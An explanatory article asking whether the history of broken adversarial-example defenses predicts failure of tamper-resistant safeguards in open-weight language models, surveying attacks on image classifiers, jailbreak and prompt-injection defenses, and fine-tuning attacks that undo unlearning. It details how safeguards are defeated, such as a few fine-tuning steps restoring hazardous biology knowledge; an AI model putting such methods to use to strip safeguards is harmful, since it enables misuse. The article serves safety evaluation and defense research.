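# Are defenses against adversarial inputs the right comparison for tamper-resistant model weights?

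## What are the two problems, and why compare them?

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in an AI model survives changes to the model itself, or how hard the safeguard is to remove. A safeguard here is a property that developers train into a model to prevent harmful use. Tamper resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, because anyone with a copy can alter it.

An older line of research concerns adversarial inputs, which are images or texts that an attacker has altered to make a model err. Researchers have proposed defenses for more than a decade, and attackers who studied those defenses broke most of them. Skeptics of tamper resistance often cite that record. How much it should count against tamper resistance depends on how similar the two problems are and on what past failures can show about a new attempt.

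### Weights, release and safeguards

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of them. During training, a program runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. It then computes the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Each such update is called a training step. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. LoRA, a variant that needs less computing power and memory, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices that are added to them.

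Gradients can also measure how the loss changes with the input while the weights stay fixed, and most attacks on image classifiers use them this way. An attacker who alters inputs and an attacker who alters weights may therefore both use gradients.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes safety harder. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found the model excessively flattering. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can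 ship filters with an open-weight model, but anyone running it can switch them off.

That leaves safeguards inside the weights, mainly refusal training and unlearning. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, though the model may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Researchers often measure it with WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test of biology knowledge used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, so a score near 25% suggests that the knowledge is gone, though a model can also score badly for other reasons.

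Both kinds are exposed to tampering, which *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines as modifying a model's weights or internal representations. Fine-tuning is the most familiar form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

### One image and its budget

A single picture can illustrate the older problem. A digital photograph of a washing machine stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one for each color channel. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most 8. A value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128, and a person still sees the same washing machine. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon). Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes this budget 8/255,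 or about 3% of the range.

An image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 of these numbers, and the attacker may change each one separately. The number of permitted images is therefore enormous, even though they look nearly identical. A permitted image that the classifier labels wrongly is an adversarial example. An attacker with white-box access (full knowledge of the model, including its weights and gradients) can search for one by following the gradient with respect to the pixels. This is an input-space attack, which changes only the model's input.

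Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how often such a search succeeds against Inception v3, an image classifier with no special defense, using a budget of 8. Their most effective method changed each image over several small steps, pushing it toward the label that the classifier considered least likely. This reduced accuracy on 102 randomly chosen images from 78.4% to 0.0%. A one-step method, which needs less computation, left 30.4% of another random sample correctly classified. A tester who tried only the one-step method would have overestimated the classifier's robustness. Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack, and the same caution applies when the attacker changes weights.

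### The two contests

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the image problem its standard form. Call it the input contest. The defender chooses weights θ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss, and S the fixed set of allowed changes, such as all those within 8/255 per pixel. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ in S that raises the loss the most for a given image. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over images. The defense succeeds if the worst-case loss is close to zero, because then no change in S will fool the classifier, however the attacker searches for one. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside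 S.

The tampering contest has a different order of play. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a defender who releases weights once and an attacker who then has unrestricted access to them but limited computing power, enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning, say. They exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the cost of the original training, since such people could train a model of their own with no safeguard in it. With a threshold for harm and a floor for usefulness added, the defender's problem can be put in a form close to the one above:

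$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{A}\ H(A(\theta))\quad\text{where}\quad \mathrm{cost}(A)\le B\ \text{ and }\ U(A(\theta))\ge u.$$

A is any procedure that turns the released weights into new ones, B is the attacker's budget, H measures how harmful the resulting model is, and U measures its general ability. The attacker wins if some A within budget B raises H to a chosen threshold while keeping U at or above the utility floor u. The defender must also keep the released model useful. Without that condition, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise.

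| | Input contest | Tampering contest |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker changes | One input at a time | The model |
| Limit on the attacker | Size of the change (ε) | Cost of the procedure (B) |
| Attacker wins when | The label is wrong | The model is harmful enough and still able enough |
| Reach of one success | That input, and sometimes others | Every later request to the altered copy |

The limits differ because the goals differ. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, because the correct answer changes along with the picture. Limiting the attacker to small changes keeps the correct answer the same. Letting the attacker change the classifier's weights would make the attack trivial, since anyone can fine-tune a classifier until it gets everything wrong. The defender of a language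 model wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input, so input changes don't have to be small to preserve a correct answer. An attacker who wants dangerous help from the model also gains little by wrecking it.

That last consideration is the case for a utility floor, though how high to set it is debatable. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% relative to its starting value. When they removed this limit, some models complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make their answers dangerous. They add that the floor may not always be necessary. Rando and colleagues go further, saying that an attacker need not preserve general capabilities at all, as long as the model reveals the harmful information. An attacker who wants one specific answer may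 not care if the model becomes bad at mathematics, and a floor based on a general test would wrongly count that attack as a failure.

Resistance can also be measured by the budget an attack needs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) fixes a family of attacks and a target loss on harmful data, then defines resistance as the smallest number of updates with which any attack in the family reaches the target. Under this definition, a guarantee is a lower bound on that number that holds for every attack in the family. A model that survives the attacks its developer happened to run does not thereby have such a bound.

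### Who draws the comparison

Rando and colleagues are pessimistic about tamper resistance. They argue that the attacker on a model built to resist fine-tuning is "strictly" more powerful than the attacker in the older problem of adversarial inputs, who can only alter the input. They add that even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) draw lessons about testing from research on adversarial inputs. They re-examined two tamper-resistant safeguards and found that small variations in the attack could defeat them. They recommend stating exactly which attacks a defense is meant to withstand and testing it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that particular defense. Research on adversarial inputs adopted these practices after its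 own defenses failed, and they hope work on tamper resistance will avoid the same fate. They also acknowledge that better versions of the methods they broke may hold up longer. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both papers, as well as several of the best-known attacks on the older defenses.

People who build safeguards also make the comparison. In the talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mazeika (2024) treated the older field as a source of methods. Mazeika presented TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, as adversarial training in which the adversary optimizes the parameters instead of the inputs. Adversarial training means training a model against simulated attacks, an approach that Mądry and colleagues derived from their formula.

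Others have used its negative results. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, considered making fine-tuning harder by adding noise to the gradients, but dropped the idea because attackers had easily defeated the equivalent defense in image classifiers. That defense is an example of obfuscated gradients, where a model appears robust only because the defense disrupts the attacker's optimization, while the underlying weakness remains.

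### What a stronger prior means

Someone who cites the older record as a reason for doubt is reasoning from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the outcome of a new one. The base rate is the share of cases in that class with a given outcome. If attackers broke 18 of 20 earlier defenses, the base rate of being broken is 90%. People often use a base rate as their prior, the probability they assign to a claim before counting the direct evidence on it. The choice of class matters because "defenses against adversarial inputs" and "security measures on devices that customers take home" are both possible classes for a tamper-resistant model, and their base rates may differ.

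When someone says that the older record justifies a "stronger" prior against tamper resistance, they could mean either its direction or its weight. A prior is stronger in direction if it is more pessimistic, say a 95% chance that a new safeguard will break instead of 80%. It is stronger in weight if it should change less when new evidence arrives.

A simple formula keeps them apart. Let p be the prior probability that a safeguard breaks, and let w be the number of direct tests that the prior is worth. After n direct tests on comparable safeguards, k of which ended in a break, the updated estimate is

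$$\frac{wp+k}{w+n}.$$

In an invented example, five of ten direct tests end in a break. A 90% prior given the weight of ten tests falls to 70%, while the same prior given the weight of a hundred tests falls only to 86%. A 95% prior given the weight of two tests falls to about 58%, so the most pessimistic of the three priors becomes the least pessimistic estimate.

Arguments about the two contests can affect p and w differently. If the holder of the weights is the more powerful attacker, that is a reason to raise p above the older base rate. If image classifiers and language models fail for different reasons, that is a reason to lower w. Someone who accepts both points can hold a prior that is more pessimistic than the older record but easily moved by direct tests.

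### Broken claims and possible defenses

A base rate of broken defenses measures how often published claims fail, such as the claim that a certain model resists several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The natural check on such a claim is a second-party test, in which people other than the defense's authors take one released θ and look for an affordable A that wins. One successful attack refutes the claim for that model. Whether tamper resistance can be achieved at all is a separate question, which depends on whether any useful θ exists against which every affordable A loses. Even an unbroken run of successful attacks would leave that question open, because weak early methods and careless testing would produce the same run. The older record is therefore mainly evidence about whether the next published claim will fail. It also gives some evidence about achievability, since repeated failure by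 capable people is what one would expect if the task were impossible.

Achievability has to be judged relative to an attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't guarantee that the safe will never open, so a burglar who gets in after an hour does not refute it.

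Mathematics can provide evidence of what is possible at a given budget, without a count of past cases. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues studied defenses that slow down the attacker's training. They proved that, for a broad class of these defenses, an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast training with a linear increase in model size. The result covers their own method and any future method in the class. It does not cover defenses that work in other ways, and they say researchers should look for those next.

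## What happened to defenses against adversarial inputs?

The record that skeptics cite comes mainly from four studies, all co-written by Nicholas Carlini. Three were published between 2017 and 2020 and deal almost entirely with image classifiers. The fourth, from 2025, is about language models. In each study, the researchers designed attacks for published defenses and compared the results with the original claims. The studies differ in how the researchers chose the defenses and in what they counted as a break, which affects how to read the totals.

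### Ten detectors, 2017

The earliest defenses were meant to make a classifier label altered images correctly. When most of these failed, researchers turned to detecting altered images and rejecting them, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed any. They tested each detector against an attacker who did not know it was present and against one with white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. Where it was informative, they added an attacker who knew the detector's design but not its weights.

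An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the image the label the attacker had chosen and the detector accepted the image as natural. Carlini and Wagner measured how much the attacker had to change an image on average, with no fixed limit on the change, and compared this with the change needed when there was no detector. A detector could therefore add some robustness even if every attack on it eventually succeeded.

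All ten detectors failed against the white-box attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets such as MNIST, which consists of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the attacker could fool every detector with changes too small to see. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed even when the attacker ignored the detector.

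One of these detectors failed because it relied on a quirk of the MNIST data. It used a clear statistical difference between natural and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edges of the images, where MNIST pixels are almost always exactly zero and existing attacks happened to change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker who knew about it could avoid creating it on MNIST too.

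Another detector came closer to working. It switched off random parts of the network several times and flagged images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack, and a tester who stopped there would have reported a useful defense. Their revised attack succeeded 98% of the time, though on CIFAR-10 it still needed changes about five times larger than usual. They called this the only detector of the ten that was "not completely broken".

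### Nine defenses and their gradients, 2018

By 2018 researchers commonly tested new defenses against strong attacks that take many small steps, and some defenses seemed to survive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness, except certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof. One of the nine papers had presented its method as a way to study adversarial examples and not as a defense.

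The attacker knew the weights and every detail of the defense except the outcomes of its random choices at run time. An attack counted as a break if it pushed accuracy below the published claim while staying within the defense's stated limit on changes to the input. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two defenses used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

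When a defense makes the gradient useless, the attacker's search stalls or wanders, and the tester records the image as correctly classified. But the classifier may still get another image within the budget wrong, in which case the tester has mistaken the failure of one search for robustness. Athalye and colleagues found three ways that defenses make the gradient useless.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. A defense called thermometer encoding replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't reflect that another digit flips just above 0.7. The network still reacts to flipped digits, and an attacker can flip many of them with a small permitted change. In the original tests, the defense kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could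 change by up to about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense. One team resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw shows how to fool the classifier on that draw, but the resulting image may not fool it on the next. Other images might still fool it on almost every draw. The team considered searching over many draws but dismissed this as computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tried left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Athalye and colleagues ran that search and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

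**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense passes the image through a very long computation. The gradient is a product of factors from each step. If each of 100 steps contributes a factor of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each contributes 1.1, it is nearly 14,000. The gradient is then too small or too large to guide the attack, even if an adversarial image lies nearby. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to clean up each image before classification, had this problem. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46%, and the new attack reduced it to 9%.

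A careful tester can look for signs of these failures. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Random guessing should not find adversarial images that a gradient search misses. An attacker who can change the image without limit should succeed every time, since they can replace the whole picture. The original results for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the first of these signs. Accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack, which uses the model's weights, but only 67% on adversarial images prepared on a different model. Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 30%.

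### Thirteen defenses with better tests, 2020

The obvious remedy was to test with adaptive attacks. Almost no papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether these better-tested defenses were robust.

Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses that had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the field's three main conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and when two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. The set is therefore deliberately varied rather than random, but they reported every defense they selected, whatever the outcome. Their attackers had white-box access and aimed for a result substantially worse than the original claim, not for zero accuracy.

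They achieved this for all thirteen defenses, and the defenses' developers confirmed the results for twelve. The drop varied widely, as these CIFAR-10 figures show. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
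| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detector added to a classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

Mixup inference raised accuracy under attack only from 42.5% to 43.9% when added to a model that already had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues thought everything about asymmetrical adversarial training had been done right, and at first they expected it to withstand their attacks. It kept some robustness, but its stronger version was less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

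Breaking ensemble diversity, a defense that combines several models trained to disagree, took hardly any new ideas. The original test ran its main attacks for only ten steps. Tripling the size of each step cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second kind of search eliminated the remaining accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tools for proper testing already existed but that authors were not using them well. They added that some of the underlying ideas might still have merit in another form.

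### Adversarial training and current scores

Adversarial training is the main exception in this record. For each batch of training images, a program searches for the changes within the budget that most damage the current model's performance, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. It repeats the search for every batch because the updated model has new weaknesses. This procedure approximates the min-max problem posed by Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the Mądry group's model below 47%.

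Adversarial training depends on the quality of the attack used in training. A model trained against a weak attack learns to resist that attack and little else. Several teams combined adversarial training with a defense that also obstructed their own attack, and got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone. In two such cases, accuracy under attack fell to 30% for thermometer encoding and nearly zero for k-winners-take-all. Even when the training goes well, it protects best against the kind of change used in it. A model trained against small changes to every pixel may be much weaker against changes measured in another way.

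*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes its current scores from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under attack with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the best model scores 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under attack with a budget of 4/255. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

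The best CIFAR-10 figure has risen from 47% to about 75% since 2018, though the two figures come from different attacks. This is real progress, but an attacker who can make only tiny changes still gets a wrong answer on about a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the best figure is 44.78%.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The best undefended models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 points above the most robust ones. Some of that gap reflects differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

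The scores under attack may still be slightly too high, since a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study. It only partially succeeded against two of them, and Tramèr and colleagues broke both completely with attacks built for each defense.

### Twelve defenses for language models, 2025

Language models brought two related problems. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer meant to prevent. A prompt injection is an instruction that diverts the model from the user's task and is hidden in material the model reads, such as an email. In both cases the attacker can write any text, so there is no perturbation budget, but the attacker can't change the weights.

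*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defenses against these attacks, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many of the defenses had been tested against a fixed list of known attack prompts or a general-purpose attack that wasn't adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defenses, allowed themselves a large amount of computing power and generally kept to the original benchmarks. Some of their attacks used access to gradients, while others relied only on the system's responses or on a detector's scores.

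| Type of defense | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate model that flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

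None of the twelve defenses held up, though PIGuard and MELON resisted more than the others. MetaSecAlign is typical: attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time in the original test and 96% in the new one. It is one of three defenses that train a model on attacks generated in advance. Nasr and colleagues say this repeats a mistake from early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect against new ones. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness.

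They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of these defenses. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on all of them. On images, by contrast, simple gradient searches had done better than any person could. A developer who tests a language model only with automated attacks may therefore be further from finding the worst case than one who tests an image classifier that way.

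In the 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be beaten. They did not design it to measure how much effort each break took, and they did not regard a few days of computing as real security. Athalye and colleagues had similarly argued that a defense is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That standard is reasonable for a defense that promises no small change will fool the classifier. It fits less well with a safeguard meant to make misuse take more effort, because these totals count an easy break the same as a hard one.

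### Weak evaluation and real difficulty

Two different things went wrong in these cases. Authors overestimated their defenses because they tested them badly, and the underlying problem was hard.

The testing errors were often mundane. Some authors stopped the search too early, as with ensemble diversity, or reused an attack written for a different defense. When testing asymmetrical adversarial training, the authors tried to fool detectors that their attack did not need to fool. The error-correcting codes defense had a numerical problem in its software that spoiled the gradients, and removing the faulty steps exposed the defense's weakness. Obfuscated gradients are mostly testing errors too.

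Better testing would have prevented the false claims, but it would not have made the models robust. Tramèr and colleagues note that most of the thirteen defenses they tested added no robustness once attacked properly. The leaderboard is the clearest evidence that the problem is hard, because its testing is standardized and the best models still misclassify many images after tiny changes. Part of the reason is that an attacker needs only one harmful change, while the defender has to rule out every permitted change. Some of the shortfall may also exist because much of the field has lost interest and moved on to language models.

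The counts of claims that failed under better attacks (10 of 10, 7 of 9, 13 of 13 and 12 of 12) are based on different standards, and adding them together would hide those differences. The leaderboard scores are better evidence of how hard the problem is, but they only cover small changes to images. Whether defending against tampering is hard for similar reasons needs separate evidence.

Secrecy explains very little of this history, because the attackers in all three image studies had the weights and could compute gradients from them. Publishing a model's weights therefore gives an attacker no knowledge that those attackers lacked. However, as Rando and colleagues point out, those attackers could not alter the model.

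## Does holding the weights give the attacker more ways to succeed?

Anyone who has a model's weights can give it any prompt an ordinary user can, and can also change the model. Rando and colleagues are therefore right to call the weight holder the more powerful attacker, as long as both attackers have the same target model and the same goal. The model and the goal both differ between attacks on image classifiers and attacks on language models, so the argument supports much less when comparing the two.

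### The containment argument

Let I be the set of attacks that only choose inputs, and let W be the set of attacks open to someone who holds the weights. Leaving the weights alone is one of the options in W and costs nothing, so W contains every attack in I. If H(a) measures how harmful the model's output becomes under attack a, then

$$I\subseteq W\quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{a\in W}H(a)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in I}H(a).$$

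Suppose that prompts alone defeat the safeguards on 60 of 100 models. Someone with the weights can use the same prompts on those 60 and may defeat some of the other 40 by changing their weights, so at most 40 safeguards survive. This compares the best attacks available with and without the weights, so a clumsy fine-tuning run can still do worse than a clever prompt. The weight holder's advantage may be large or negligible.

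Resistance to fine-tuning is therefore not enough to prevent misuse. If a prompt gets past the safeguard, the weight holder doesn't need to fine-tune.

This argument can't predict how often tamper-resistant safeguards will fail from the record of image defenses. Attackers broke most image defenses without changing the weights, and weight holders can do more. It doesn't follow that weight holders will break at least as large a share of tamper-resistant safeguards, because the two groups of defenses protect different models against different goals. Someone who can fine-tune an image classifier can simply ruin it, so containment implies that every classifier fails. That 100% failure rate is useless as a forecast for language models, whose defenders don't mind if attackers ruin their own copies.

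The defender's task also differs, possibly in the defender's favor. A classifier has to give the right answer for each image, while a safeguard only has to prevent certain outputs. Rando and colleagues write that some researchers think this makes the newer problem easier. They reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

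Containment does apply to some of the recent results. Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025, puts its safeguard in the weights, and their prompts beat it every time. Anyone who downloads that model can do the same. Several of the other eleven were separate detectors, which a person running the model themselves would leave out. These results set a minimum for how often a weight holder would succeed against those particular models, but not against a new safeguard that prompts have not yet defeated.

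### How many dimensions an attack needs

Another way to compare the attackers is to count the numbers each can adjust. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three color channels, or 3,072 numbers. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. A mid-sized language model has about 8 billion weights, more than 50,000 times as many as the larger image. Rando and colleagues write that the space of weights often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the space of inputs.

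Most fine-tuning attacks don't need all those dimensions. In LoRA, the update to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+AB.$$

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-8 update uses an A of 4,096 by 8 and a B of 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, which is 1/256 of the matrix and less than half the count for the 224-pixel image. By this measure, an attacker using LoRA on one matrix would be weaker than one altering a photograph, which seems wrong. An attacker would normally adapt many matrices, which raises the total. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that even at rank 1, the smallest setting, LoRA trains at least 3 million numbers across the whole of Llama-3-8B.

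Research on intrinsic dimension helps explain why the raw count is misleading. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable values that is enough to learn it to a chosen standard. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated it by restricting fine-tuning to a random slice of the weight space. They wrote the new weights as

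$$\theta=\theta_0+P(z),$$

where θ₀ is the original model, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads those d numbers across all the weights. They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gave 85% accuracy, for example, the target was 76.5%.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 numbers to reach the target on a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples took 774. A random slice with 207 dimensions would almost certainly miss a single rare solution, so the slice worked because a great many settings of the weights solve the task. An attacker's chance of success depends on how common the successful settings are and how easily a search reaches them, which the total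 number of weights doesn't measure.

The 90% standard is lenient on a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets about half the answers right. The trends are more informative than the exact figures. Intrinsic dimension fell steadily as pretraining went on, and larger models generally needed fewer numbers than smaller ones. If harmful fine-tuning follows the same pattern, an attacker can change a larger model by tuning fewer numbers, even though it has more weights to protect.

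Morris and colleagues found a similar result in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers. Training just 196 numbers achieved 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, averaged over six sets of math problems. Training 13 numbers raised accuracy on one set of word problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation requires a model to absorb many details irrelevant to solving the problem, while a reward carries little information but nearly all of it is relevant.

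None of these experiments involved a safeguard, but they suggest that a small update can be enough when the model already has the ability and the attacker only has to bring it out. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes a mechanism for this, in which current unlearning methods add a single inhibitor that blocks access to the knowledge in certain contexts, and fine-tuning on a few of the "forgotten" facts removes the inhibitor for all of them. The experiments in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* are consistent with this. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples, which can't have taught the model biology, recovered most of the hazardous ability of models edited with RMU, a leading unlearning method.

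### Gradients on weights and on text

Someone holding the weights has access to gradients, but so did the attackers in the image studies. The weight holder does have an advantage over people who attack language models through text. A pixel can go from 120 to 121 and a weight from 0.500 to 0.501, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Text attackers can't do this because text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing in between.

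Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can use gradients to find an embedding that works better, but must then swap it for the embedding of a real token. Suppose embeddings had only one dimension, the real tokens were at 0, 1 and 2, and an attack worked only between 1.3 and 1.6. A gradient search will find 1.4, but the nearest real token is at 1, where the attack fails.

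*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) recounts that Wen and colleagues (2023) called this the projection gap. They switched to the nearest real tokens before every computation of the loss, which kept the search close to usable text. This method found good prompts for image generators but performed poorly for jailbreaking in the 2026 tests. Another approach, GCG, uses gradients to suggest token swaps, tries them and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues call such methods brittle because of the conversion to tokens, and Rando and colleagues describe searches over text as close to random. The number of possible prompts makes the search harder, since a list of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts.

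An attacker with the weights doesn't have to convert the attack into tokens. They can adjust the weights directly or feed the model embeddings that match no token. As a search problem, tampering is therefore closer to attacking images than to jailbreaking, which is a reason to expect automated attacks on weights to get nearer to the worst case than automated attacks on prompts do. This isn't guaranteed, because pixels are nearly continuous too, and many image defenses still disrupted the attacker's gradients.

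### Tampering and unseen prompts

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much the extra options help the attacker. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, kept eight versions from different points in each training run, and added a public model made with TAR. They attacked all 65 models in eleven ways, five through the input and six by tampering, and recorded how much each attack raised the score on WMDP-Bio. None of the unlearning methods involved training against the five input attacks, so these attacks represented prompts that a developer hasn't foreseen.

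Their two main fine-tuning attacks, one with LoRA and one on all the weights, used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The better of the two matched or beat the best input-space attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute contributed an attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the version of each method that best combined forgetting with general ability.

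| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
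| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Across the eight methods, the best input-space attack raised the score by 4.5 points on average, and the best tampering attack raised it by about 34. A single training step on 64 examples raised it by more than 25 points for six of the eight. TAR held up best, but the model trained with it scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled to write fluently.

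Prompts did better than tampering on the original model, which had no unlearning to undo. This is consistent with the containment argument, because someone with the weights could use those prompts too. It also shows that the large gains from fine-tuning came from undoing the unlearning rather than simply making the model better at biology questions.

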